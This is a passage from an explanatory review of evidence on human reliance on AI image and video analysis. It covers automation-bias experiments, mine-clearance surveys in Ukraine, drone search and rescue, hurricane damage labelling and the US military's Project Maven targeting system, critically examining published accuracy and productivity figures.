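A null result from so few people can rule out only large effects. With clear footage, people made about 216 decisions for each kind of label. Assuming the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a wrong label on accuracy, compared with no label, runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 6. With blurred footage, they made 108 decisions per label, and the interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 18. An average loss of 18 points, like the one after the robot disagreed, is therefore unlikely under these conditions. But wrong labels could easily have reduced accuracy by five points, which would matter over thousands of decisions.

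Blurring the footage was also a poor test of how people respond to labels when they are uncertain, because the cadets became more confident in their decisions, although blurring lowered overall accuracy from 77.6% to 69.4%. They were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong.

The largest errors involved the camera, which had an unusual shape, and had little to do with the labels. Many cadets shot the person holding the camera. When the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers' model estimated the chance of a right decision at 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held the camera. With blurred footage, these figures fell to 87% and 20%. The paper describes the cadets as hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

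Correct labels could have helped most in the clips with the camera. But the statistical model estimated one average effect of labels across all the cabin clips, including those with a rifle, where nearly everyone decided correctly anyway. It therefore can't show whether correct labels prevented any shootings of people with cameras, or whether wrong labels caused more.

### Guidance on real and artificial faces

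In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues had 295 people judge whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or an AI-generated image. Each face appeared next to a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants were told the predictions came from an AI, and the others were told they came from humans.

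People followed the two sources about equally. Their answers matched the AI's predictions for 48.4 of the 80 faces on average and the human predictions for 46.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. An experiment needs to compare AI advice with human advice to show that people favour machines in particular. The aircraft experiment also did this, and neither the cadets nor the young people in the comparison group responded significantly differently to the two.

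Participants' answers matched 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues concluded that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But people who ignored the guidance would also have matched more right predictions than wrong ones if they were fairly good at the task. At the 67% accuracy from earlier work without guidance, which the researchers used for comparison, they would have matched about 27 right predictions and 13 wrong ones.

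By this comparison, correct guidance added between three and four correct answers, and wrong guidance added about four wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 66%, almost the same as without guidance, because the two effects cancelled out. The harm may have been greater than the benefit, because people in the earlier work scored about 71% on the faces chosen for this experiment. The researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the guidance, so they can't tell which answers it changed.

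### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how much participants could see, how uncertain they were and what they knew about the aid.

| Experiment | What people could check | How accurate or sure they were | What they knew about the aid | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Nothing, once the symbol had gone | 72% and 65% right at first, confidence about 55 out of 100 | It was fallible but programmed for such images | They changed 58% and 67% of answers when contradicted, whether right or wrong |
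| Kahn and colleagues | A partly hidden aircraft, for up to 10 seconds | Cadets 77% and public 52% right in practice | It was well tested or still in testing | Cadets followed it in about 8% of rounds, the public in 18% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | A person and an object, filmed for about 20 seconds | 78% right with clear footage and 69% with blurred, very confident | Labels could be wrong, and they could often see that one was | No significant effect |
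| Pearson and colleagues | The face being judged | About 67% to 71% right in earlier work | It might be useful | About four to six more wrong answers in 40 |

The results in the last column have different denominators. For example, the public's 18% includes rounds in which people were wrong before they received the wrong advice. If their first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, they gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, compared with about 11% for the cadets. These are rough estimates, but they make a better comparison with the robot experiment.

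People probably responded differently to the robot and the labels mainly because of what they could see. A cadet who saw "rifle" written over a phone could look at the phone. The students could not check the robot's claim, because the symbol was no longer there, and they had no way of discovering that the robot was guessing. The cadets could also learn that the aid was unreliable. About half of the labels they saw were wrong, and many said that they stopped trusting the system after the first mistake.

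Uncertainty also mattered within some of the experiments. In the first robot experiment, students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. However, in the comparison of cadets and the public, practice scores did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

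Unlike a label, the robot also repeated its objection if a student kept an answer it had disputed, and it did so before the student decided about the missile. But the version with a text box changed nearly as many answers, so this pressure can't explain much of the difference. The best test would use the same footage throughout and vary only its sharpness, the feedback and what people were told about the aid.

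These comparisons suggest that wrong readings are most dangerous when nobody can easily check them. A commander who reads "armed man approaching the road" in a log, without access to the footage, is in much the same position as the students after the symbol had disappeared, and so is an analyst whose live feed has moved on.

All four experiments used advice that was right about half the time, far less often than would be acceptable in a working system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Cadets who ignored these unreliable labels could therefore still follow a wrong label from a detector that had been right a hundred times in a row, although relying on such a detector would usually be sensible.

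The experiments also gave people only two answers to choose from, whereas an analyst can write "unidentified object". AI advice may make people less willing to admit such uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. People gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. In video review, an AI that suggests "rifle" could lead an analyst to misidentify an object they would otherwise have reported as unidentified.

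### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

Organisations often ask users how much they trust a system, because asking is much easier than testing them with planted errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. A user may still check every alert from a system they trust, or accept alerts from one they distrust because they have no time to check.

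In some of the experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way to it. In the second robot experiment, so were those who rated it as better at the task than themselves. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so their behaviour may have influenced the ratings. Someone who had given way to the robot four times might rate it as intelligent to justify having done so.

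In the nine-country survey, people with more trust in AI tended to change their answers more often. Describing the AI as well tested made a substantial difference among people with above-average trust but mattered less to the rest. People who distrust AI in general may therefore pay little attention to evidence that a particular system works.

The West Point comparison found no significant link between general attitudes to AI and following wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, although they scored slightly higher on the trust scale. Their more detailed answers make this less surprising. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and beneficial, but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. A single trust score does not capture this mix of views. The statistical model also used only 870 rounds,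 so it could have missed an effect that would show up among 9,000 people.

*Show me the evidence*, a 2026 experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But within each of three groups that saw different displays, the correlation was negative, and in two of them it was statistically significant. This can happen if the displays that produce more trust also produce more agreement. A manager who compares trust scores across teams with different software could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about individual reviewers.

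People may also rely on an AI for reasons other than trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily. They complained of invented facts and weak mathematics, but asking an AI had social advantages over asking a human expert. A tired person reviewing drone images might likewise accept a detector's results without trusting it much, because the alternative is to look through thousands more images.

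When and how people are asked about their trust probably matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance in earlier research. It hypothesized that people's trust in the assistant after one decision would predict whether they accepted its advice on the next. Asking people about a particular system while they work seems more likely to be informative than a general questionnaire about AI. Even so, the experienced US Army drone operators in the earlier simulator experiment gave similar trust ratings to systems with 10% and 30% false alerts.

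People are also not very accurate about how much they rely on a machine. In the experiment with faces, participants who said they had always used the guidance matched it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces, while those who said they had read it but not used it matched it on 43.5. The Australian cadets reported that wrong labels had harmed 34% of their decisions with clear footage and 45% with blurred footage, yet the labels had no measurable effect on accuracy in either case. To find out whether its reviewers rely too much on a machine, a rescue team or police force should therefore test them on footage whose contents it knows, including some wrong machine readings, rather than ask them.

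## Field studies in rescue, disaster response and mine clearance

Rescue and survey teams rarely do the same job twice, once with software and once without, so field studies rely on weaker comparisons. One of the most detailed comes from mine clearance in Ukraine.

### Mapping minefields in Ukraine

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation, has worked on clearing mines and other explosives in Ukraine since 2022. Clearance begins with a *non-technical survey*, in which a small team interviews local people, looks for visible evidence and outlines dangerous ground on a map without entering it. The team marks a *confirmed hazardous area* where it has direct evidence, such as a mine lying on the surface. Where it has only indirect evidence, such as a trench line or a second-hand account of minelaying, it marks a *suspected hazardous area*, which is usually larger to leave a safety margin.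 A badly drawn outline is expensive because clearance may take years, whereas a survey may take days.

Drones photograph the ground for these surveys, and staff used to search the pictures frame by frame. Since December 2023 the organisation has also used SpotlightAI, a program that marks possible explosives in the photographs. A person then confirms each mark, labels it as suspect or removes it. Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* reports that by October 2025 the program had processed over a million images and reviewers had confirmed more than 17,600 of the points it marked. The paper does not report how many marks reviewers removed or how many visible items the program missed, so readers cannot calculate its precision or detection rate.

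Norwegian People's Aid reports in *NPA Ukraine Conducts Pilot Project with Safe Pro AI* that the survey teams supplied their own pictures of contaminated fields to train the model, and learned to take photographs that met its standards. This gave the program an advantage that many detectors lack, but it may do worse for a team in another country with different soil, plants and weapons.

### The six-week comparison

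From 1 August to 8 September 2025, Htut compared two survey teams working in the same region, one with SpotlightAI and one without. The organisation randomly assigned each team different villages.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Sites covered | 11 | 4 |
| Total area of those sites | 109 hectares | 80 hectares |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
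| Combined size of those areas | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |
| Hazardous area per person-hour | 58 m² | 120 m² |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Person-hours on "other activities" | 123.5 | 78 |

The team with AI identified 2.08 times as much hazardous area per person-hour as the other team. But it did not finish tasks faster. It took 163 person-hours for each confirmed area, and the other team took about 162.

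The twofold difference comes from the sizes of four hazardous areas. Each team found two, and those found by the team with AI were about twice as large on average. The size of a minefield depends mainly on whoever laid it, and random assignment of 15 sites can easily give one team the larger minefields. If the teams had swapped villages, the team without AI might have found the larger total area.

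The team without AI also went on more callouts to deal with explosives, 13 compared with the other team's four. Htut's breakdown of hours doesn't list callouts separately, so they may account for some of the "other activities". If all hours spent on other activities are excluded, the team without AI identified 93 square metres per person-hour and the team with AI identified 158, which lowers the ratio from 2.08 to about 1.7.

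The hours spent on image analysis are a more direct test of the software. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advertises a "potential" 90% reduction in image analysis time for these surveys. In the comparison, the team with AI spent slightly longer on image analysis than the team without it, but it also flew its drones for twice as long. It spent 1.7 hours analysing images per hour of flying, compared with 3.3 for the other team. Htut does not give the number of photographs, but if flying time is a fair guide to it, the software may have roughly halved the analysis time per photograph.

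Early publicity reported a much larger gain. According to Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025), an 18-month field study had found a productivity gain of over 800%. Htut's six-week comparison found a 108% gain in hazardous area per person-hour.

### What the study means by accuracy

Htut also reports that the team with AI was 2.85 times as accurate. This figure is the ratio between the shares of assigned land that the two teams classed as confirmed hazardous area, which were 4.88% with AI and 1.71% without. Htut reasons that a team can confirm an area only by finding direct evidence, so a larger confirmed area suggests that the team found more evidence.

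This is a proxy for accuracy, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose two teams each survey 100 hectares and map every minefield perfectly, but one team's land has a two-hectare minefield and the other's has a six-hectare one. By this measure, the second team is three times as accurate. A team can also raise its score by drawing its outlines too large, although the survey is supposed to produce tight ones.

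Htut's other accuracy measure is the number of explosive items identified per callout, which was 7.75 with AI and 1.77 without. That number also depends on how many items were present.

The organisation could use clearance results to measure how accurate the outlines were. If deminers recorded where they found explosives, it could calculate how much clean land each outline had included. It would also have to check some land outside the outlines to find out what they had left out.

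### Why so few sites produced so much hazardous area

Htut also examined monthly records from November 2023 to February 2025. In the year after a four-month training period, teams used SpotlightAI at 13.4% of sites, and these sites accounted for 76.4% of the confirmed hazardous area. Dividing each share of the area by the matching share of sites gives the relative yield per site:

with AI: 76.4 ÷ 13.4 = 5.70

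without AI: (100 − 76.4) ÷ (100 − 13.4) = 23.6 ÷ 86.6 = 0.27

ratio: 5.70 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 21

Htut reports that the sites where teams used AI yielded 5.7 times as much hazardous area per site as the average for all sites. They yielded about 21 times as much per site as the sites where teams did not use AI.

Better detection is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. If all the sites had been equally contaminated, teams without the software would have had to miss about 95% of the hazardous area that teams with it would have found. The six-week comparison shows no sign of such a gap.

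A simpler explanation is that teams used the software where they already expected to find explosives. Ukraine's national mine action centre assigns sites by village, and many of these sites turn out to contain no hazard. A team that finds no sign of fighting in a village has little reason to photograph its fields and process the pictures. Suppose that 175 of 1,000 sites each contain one hazardous area of the same size. If teams use the software at 134 of those 175 sites and nowhere else, they use it at 13.4% of all sites, which contain 77% of the hazardous area. These percentages almost exactly match the real figures, even if the software finds nothing that people would have missed.

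Htut does not explain how teams chose where to use the software, so readers cannot calculate how much of the difference comes from this selection effect, which could account for nearly all of it.

The records also count some land more than once. In September 2024, more hazardous area was attributed to SpotlightAI than all the survey teams together identified that month. Htut suggests that clearance teams may have processed some areas again before starting work. In January and February 2025, when snow stopped new drone surveys, teams used the software on a backlog of old ones. The total attributed to SpotlightAI by October 2025, 52.5 million square metres, was also larger than the just over 51 million that Norwegian People's Aid identified between 2022 and 2025.

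The monthly records show that the teams kept using the software for over a year and that it fitted into their work, but not what they would have found without it. A fairer test would give the same photographs to two analysts, only one of whom could see the software's marks. This would require no extra flights, and differences between villages would no longer matter. Alternatively, the organisation could let each team decide which sites to photograph before choosing at random which of those sites get the software.

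### A search that succeeded and one that failed

Phone data narrowed the search for Nicola Ivaldo on Monviso to 183 hectares of the north face before any software was involved. ExplorersWeb reports that drones took about 2,600 photographs in five hours and that software analysed them in an afternoon. According to India TV (2026), the software flagged dozens of possible anomalies, some of which people had to assess. One was a red object, and rescuers sent a drone back to confirm that it was Ivaldo's helmet. At most a few per cent of the flags led to him, but checking a few dozen took little work.

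The software probably saved less time than the weeks or months of work reported in *Гора Монвизо*, a web page about the mountain. At one minute per photograph, one person would need about 43 hours to view all 2,600, and four people could do it in under two days. Steep, broken rock might take longer to inspect. The same page reports that the rescue organisation and its partners had spent a year and a half refining the system to recognise colours and shapes in mountain terrain.

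Much of the benefit came from the drones themselves. Fox News describes sheer cliffs, loose rock and sudden weather changes that make searching there slow and dangerous. The drones spared climbers that danger, and would have done so even if people instead of AI had examined every picture.

The search for Patricia Wu-Murad in Japan required much more human work. Besides the detector that flagged 1,377 images, Manzini and Murphy used a program that looks for pixels of unusual colour. It flagged 5,234 images, and people checked them all but found nothing worth passing on. An earlier version of the detector, run in a hurry to give the search teams some results, flagged 1,522. The three lists add up to 8,133 checks, equal to 43% of all the images, although some images were probably on more than one list. At one minute each, the checks would take about 136 hours, while the final detector processed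 all the images in less than five.

The four images that reached the search teams each contained something the reviewers could not immediately explain, though none appeared to show a person.

Wu-Murad may not have been in the footage, since Murphy and Manzini judged that the drones had covered only a small part of the search area, which had dense tree cover and steep cliffs. The detector also failed to mark members of the search team, the only people known to be in the footage, and this is much better evidence against it than its failure to find Wu-Murad.

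By 2023, Murphy and Manzini knew of only three real wilderness searches that had used computer vision. The only success was in Poland in 2021, where the missing hiker could walk and was in the open in a normal posture. In another of the searches, after floods in Texas in 2015, the software did not find the victims, who were probably covered in mud and tangled in debris. These cases suggest that the software works best when a person is easy to see, but three searches are too few to separate the effect of visibility from differences in software, terrain and flying.

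News reports can't provide a success rate either, because finding a red helmet on a mountain is newsworthy, while a search that finds nothing may never be described publicly. It is therefore especially useful that Manzini and Murphy published their failure, along with their images and code.

### Damage labels after hurricanes

Disaster teams have an advantage over search teams because the buildings they assess are still there to inspect. Much of the research on AI damage assessment from drone images comes from one group at Texas A&M University, which built the model that graded 415 buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene.

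The model's 18 minutes of processing were a small part of the time needed to deliver results. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, report that they typically received images about a day after hearing that drones had collected them. At Dekle Beach in Florida, the field team reduced the resolution of its imagery to send it sooner. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution imagery, 82.6% of the labels changed.

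Misplaced building outlines caused further errors. The model uses existing map outlines to tell which pixels belong to each building, and an outline that is slightly off may cover a lawn instead of a roof. Correcting the outlines at Dekle Beach changed the labels of 18 of the 46 buildings there (39.1%). The earlier percentage represents 38 of the same 46 buildings, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for other places. Both measure how often the labels changed, not how often they were wrong. Human review worked here, but the reviewers were the researchers who had built the system, and a county emergency office may not have anyone able to recognise such a problem.

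Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies to use the system. The trainees asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model and were more interested in whether its output would fit their existing procedures. The researchers did not measure whether the system improved or sped up any decisions during the hurricanes.

A related model marked damaged roads after the same storms. It could process about three square miles of imagery in five minutes on a desktop computer, so a field team could run it without sending the images elsewhere. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that responders said in conversations afterwards that they checked reports of damage immediately but largely ignored "clear road" labels, which were very common. They tolerated more errors when the results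 arrived earlier.

Responders who work this way may not discover that the model missed damage until a vehicle reaches a blocked road. In tests, the model had almost never labelled partly damaged roads correctly. Responders still found it useful early on, when they had little other information. Treating "clear road" as "no damage detected" would be safer for route planning.

### When people disagree about the correct label

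Researchers usually judge a damage model by comparing its labels with those people assign from aerial images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent such human labels are by comparing labels from drone and satellite images of the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The labellers used the same scale for both, from "no damage" to "destroyed", and those working on satellite images did not see the drone images.

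The drone and satellite labels disagreed for at least 29% of buildings. This is the lowest of four estimates, because many buildings appeared in several satellite images and the researchers chose a satellite label that matched the drone label whenever there was one. When they instead used the satellite image closest in time to the drone image, the labels disagreed for 32% of buildings. Labels from different satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time, so inconsistency between satellite labels can't explain most of the disagreement with the drone labels.

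Satellite labels generally showed less damage than drone labels, though the two sources gave similar numbers of destroyed buildings. Drone images are much sharper and may show missing roof tiles that satellite images can't. But flood damage inside a house may not be visible in either, and the researchers had no ground inspections to check which labels were right.

Even without inspections, the disagreement sets a minimum for the number of errors. If two labels for a building differ, and the building did not change between the pictures, at least one label is wrong about its condition. For every 100 buildings, the two sets must therefore contain at least 29 errors in total, an average error rate of at least 14.5% per set. A model that matched one set perfectly would be marked wrong on 29 of those buildings when scored against the other. If a new model agrees with human labels five percentage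 points more often than an old one, it may only be better at reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

The meaning of a label also depends on the image. "No damage" may fairly describe what is visible in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, while a drone image of the same roof shows a hole. An insurance assessor who treats the satellite label as a description of the house will then be wrong.

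Adding human reviewers reduces disagreement but does not remove it. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) followed 74,128 building labels through two rounds of checking. The 187 labellers were mostly high-school students with brief training. Each image tile they labelled went to one reviewer, and a committee then reviewed the results.

| Image source | First labels that differed from the committee's | Labels the committee changed after one review |
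|---|---|---|
| Drone | Not recorded | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 36.95% | 20.86% |

The reviewers' main weakness was failing to correct labels. The committee accepted 77.2% of their changes to satellite labels, but it also changed 20.3% of the satellite labels they had left unchanged. No AI had suggested these labels, so this was not automation bias. People may find it easier to accept an existing label than to judge the building afresh. If so, people checking a machine's labels would have the same weakness.

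The differences between image sources may not be due to sharpness alone, because the labellers and the disasters also differed. The committee could also have been wrong, because its members could discuss difficult cases but were still judging from aerial images.

Treating a reading of drone images as fact can have serious consequences. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on the aftermath of Hurricane Laura in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where officials relied on drone images instead of inspections on the ground. People mislabelled the damage, without any AI involved, and their mistakes led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

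Inspecting some of the buildings on the ground would have revealed how often the labels were wrong. The largest comparison with ground inspections that the researchers found covered only 830 buildings. An agency that can't visit every house could still send inspectors to a random sample, including houses labelled as undamaged, and require a visit before demolishing any house.

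## Military video analysis in use: Project Maven

A military analyst often has to judge a building or vehicle from imagery alone, unlike an emergency agency, which can send an inspector to a damaged house. Project Maven is the US military's best-known attempt to automate part of this analysis. It began in 2017 as software to help analysts review drone video. The platform that grew out of it now helps commanders choose targets, including in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials have published many figures on its speed and scale, but very few on its errors.

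### A backlog of unwatched video

Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, describe the project's origins in an essay for the Modern War Institute. US drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of full-motion video in 2011. By one estimate, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, collected about 700,000 hours in 2017. It would take 350 people working full-time for a year to watch that much video once. In 2016, a senior Pentagon official visiting Baghdad asked who was analysing the video from tactical drones and was told that no one was.

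Analysts also missed things in the video they did watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives the example of five people who looked at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) is the fullest public account of the programme. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, describes the demonstration that helped win approval. A start-up received $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy defense secretary approved the project in April 2017.

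The Pentagon publicly presented Maven as an aid to intelligence analysts. But *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, and his backers intended from the start to use AI for targeting. Cukor also pushed the military to use minimally tested software in real wars, arguing that it would not improve otherwise. Many of the early performance figures therefore come from operations, where nobody had a complete list of what was in the footage.

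### The first detectors

In December 2017, the Maven team sent its first detector to the Middle East to analyse video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reported that after a week the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

Other accounts of the early software are much less favourable. Shultz and Clarke put its detection accuracy at only around 50%, and say it had trouble telling men, women and children apart. According to Kraus, special operations troops in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, although more than half its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and the next year in Afghanistan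 mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

These figures may not contradict each other, because "accuracy" can refer to different measures. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles and people, and the detector marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows. Its detection rate is 80%, but its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is only 44%. It is unclear from these accounts which measure the 80% was.

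The early software also had some successes. During one raid, it marked a person hiding in bushes whom no one watching had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

The shepherd case shows that a detector can help protect civilians as well as find targets. But the testers already knew that someone was in the clip, and the published account does not include the number of false marks in the rest of the video.

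### Tanks, snow and unfamiliar ground

The best-known comparison of people and software comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg found that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software, which fell to 30% in snow. The comparison used several types of imagery, not only drone video. Soldiers may also have done worse in snow, but the published summary includes no separate figure for them.

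Software that is worse than a soldier at judging a single picture can still help find more tanks. Suppose these figures are detection rates, and analysts look only at what the software marks. They will find 84% of the 60% of tanks that it marks, or about half of all the tanks. Without the software, they will find 84% of the tanks in whatever footage they have time to watch. The software helps if they would otherwise have time to watch less than 60% of the footage, or less than 30% in snow. This assumes that tanks are spread evenly through the footage and that analysts can check every mark.

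Long after the US began using Maven to support Ukraine, the system was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, an area ten kilometres by ten would have 1,000 incorrect detections, and dismissing them at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours. This rate is one of the few published figures on Maven's false alarms. Calculating Maven's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, would also require the number of correct detections.

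Models performed much worse in unfamiliar terrain. Those that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book also reports figures below 30%, and at times below 10%, for the first models in new terrain. In Ukraine, the software had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

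The military responded by retraining the models quickly, sometimes overnight, though this works only for errors that users notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

All these figures describe software from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well be much better. In its public statements about Maven in 2026, the Pentagon gave numbers of targets, users and pages of text, but no newer accuracy figures.

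### Three functions in one system

Google worked on the early detectors but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main partner and built the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes this platform from the wider Maven programme, which also includes the detectors. By 2024, Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources, and drone video was only one type.

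In a typical sequence, a detector puts a yellow box around a possible target in a live drone or satellite feed, and a person reviews the label. The platform shows the object on a map with information from radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The user selects it as a target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same system. Language models help search documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. In the March interview, Manson said these models were speeding up decisions in Iran but were not finding targets in the imagery.

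| Function | What it does | Evidence people cite | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and image analysis | Marks people, vehicles and buildings | Software identified tanks about 60% of the time | How many marks were false, and performance on drone video alone |
| Data fusion | Shows imagery, signals and reports together | Analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data, by Cukor's estimate | Whether the data are correct and up to date |
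| Recommendation | Ranks targets and ways to strike them | US forces struck over 1,000 targets in a day | How many recommendations were wrong, and how many people rejected |

Success at one function is weak evidence of success at the others. In a 2020 exercise, the Army made its first strike on a target found by AI, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*. The target was a disused tank identified in satellite images, so the strike showed little about how well software could follow people in drone video. Accurate video analysis also does not correct an outdated map. An outdated map was a problem in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to a preliminary US assessment described by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

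A correct detection can also contribute to the wrong decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most US surveillance was focused on his compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If his account is true, the decision to attack was wrong even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. The detection could not establish who was inside or what they intended.

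### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most often cited staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Many consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history.

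The comparison is good evidence that the targeting cell needed far less labour, but it can't show whether 20 people would make as few mistakes in a war as 2,000. The report does not define "performance" or give error rates for either cell. Probasco's research team interviewed people involved in developing the system and watched one exercise. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq worked in a real war. The figure of 20 also appears to cover only the targeting cell, and not staff at the 21 or more companies that helped develop the software.

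It also does not isolate the effect of video analysis. Before the new platform, staff had to gather images, request permissions and match weapons to targets largely by hand. Automating those steps could save a great deal of labour even if the software identified no objects.

Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If one person made each decision and a cell of 20 shared the work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. That might be enough time to dismiss an obvious rock, but not to find out who is in a house.

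### The war with Iran

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS. Defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

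The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that software found a missile launcher in drone video, or only that it ranked the aircraft able to hit a building already on a list. The public totals don't distinguish between these cases, so they can't show how much video analysis contributed.

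Some claims about speed describe the system's capacity rather than its actual use. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's detectors, told Manson that US forces could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day. The official said computer vision raised that to 1,000 and language models raised it to 5,000. The 13,000 targets in Iran average 342 a day, about a fifteenth of 5,000. This doesn't disprove the claim, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, weapons and available targets.

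The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets. Klare notes that The New York Times and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. If even 1% of the targets were mistakes, 130 strikes would have been wrong.

The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and a Marine Corps licence that took effect in October covers all its commands. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. But Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics and budgeting, so the number of users is weak evidence of how much analysts trust its reading of video.

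Maven's language models may also be changing. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon told its contractors to remove it, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A replacement would need its own tests, since its errors may differ from Claude's.

The war was still going on in late November 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them might be unable to keep up.

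### Whether faster targeting means less review

The best argument for Maven is that it saves time on tasks that require little judgement. Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software halved the gathering time, they could spend about half the day on analysis, roughly 17 times as much as before. They could then process many more targets while examining each one for longer. The estimate is rough and comes from the programme's founder, but it shows that working faster does not have to mean less review.

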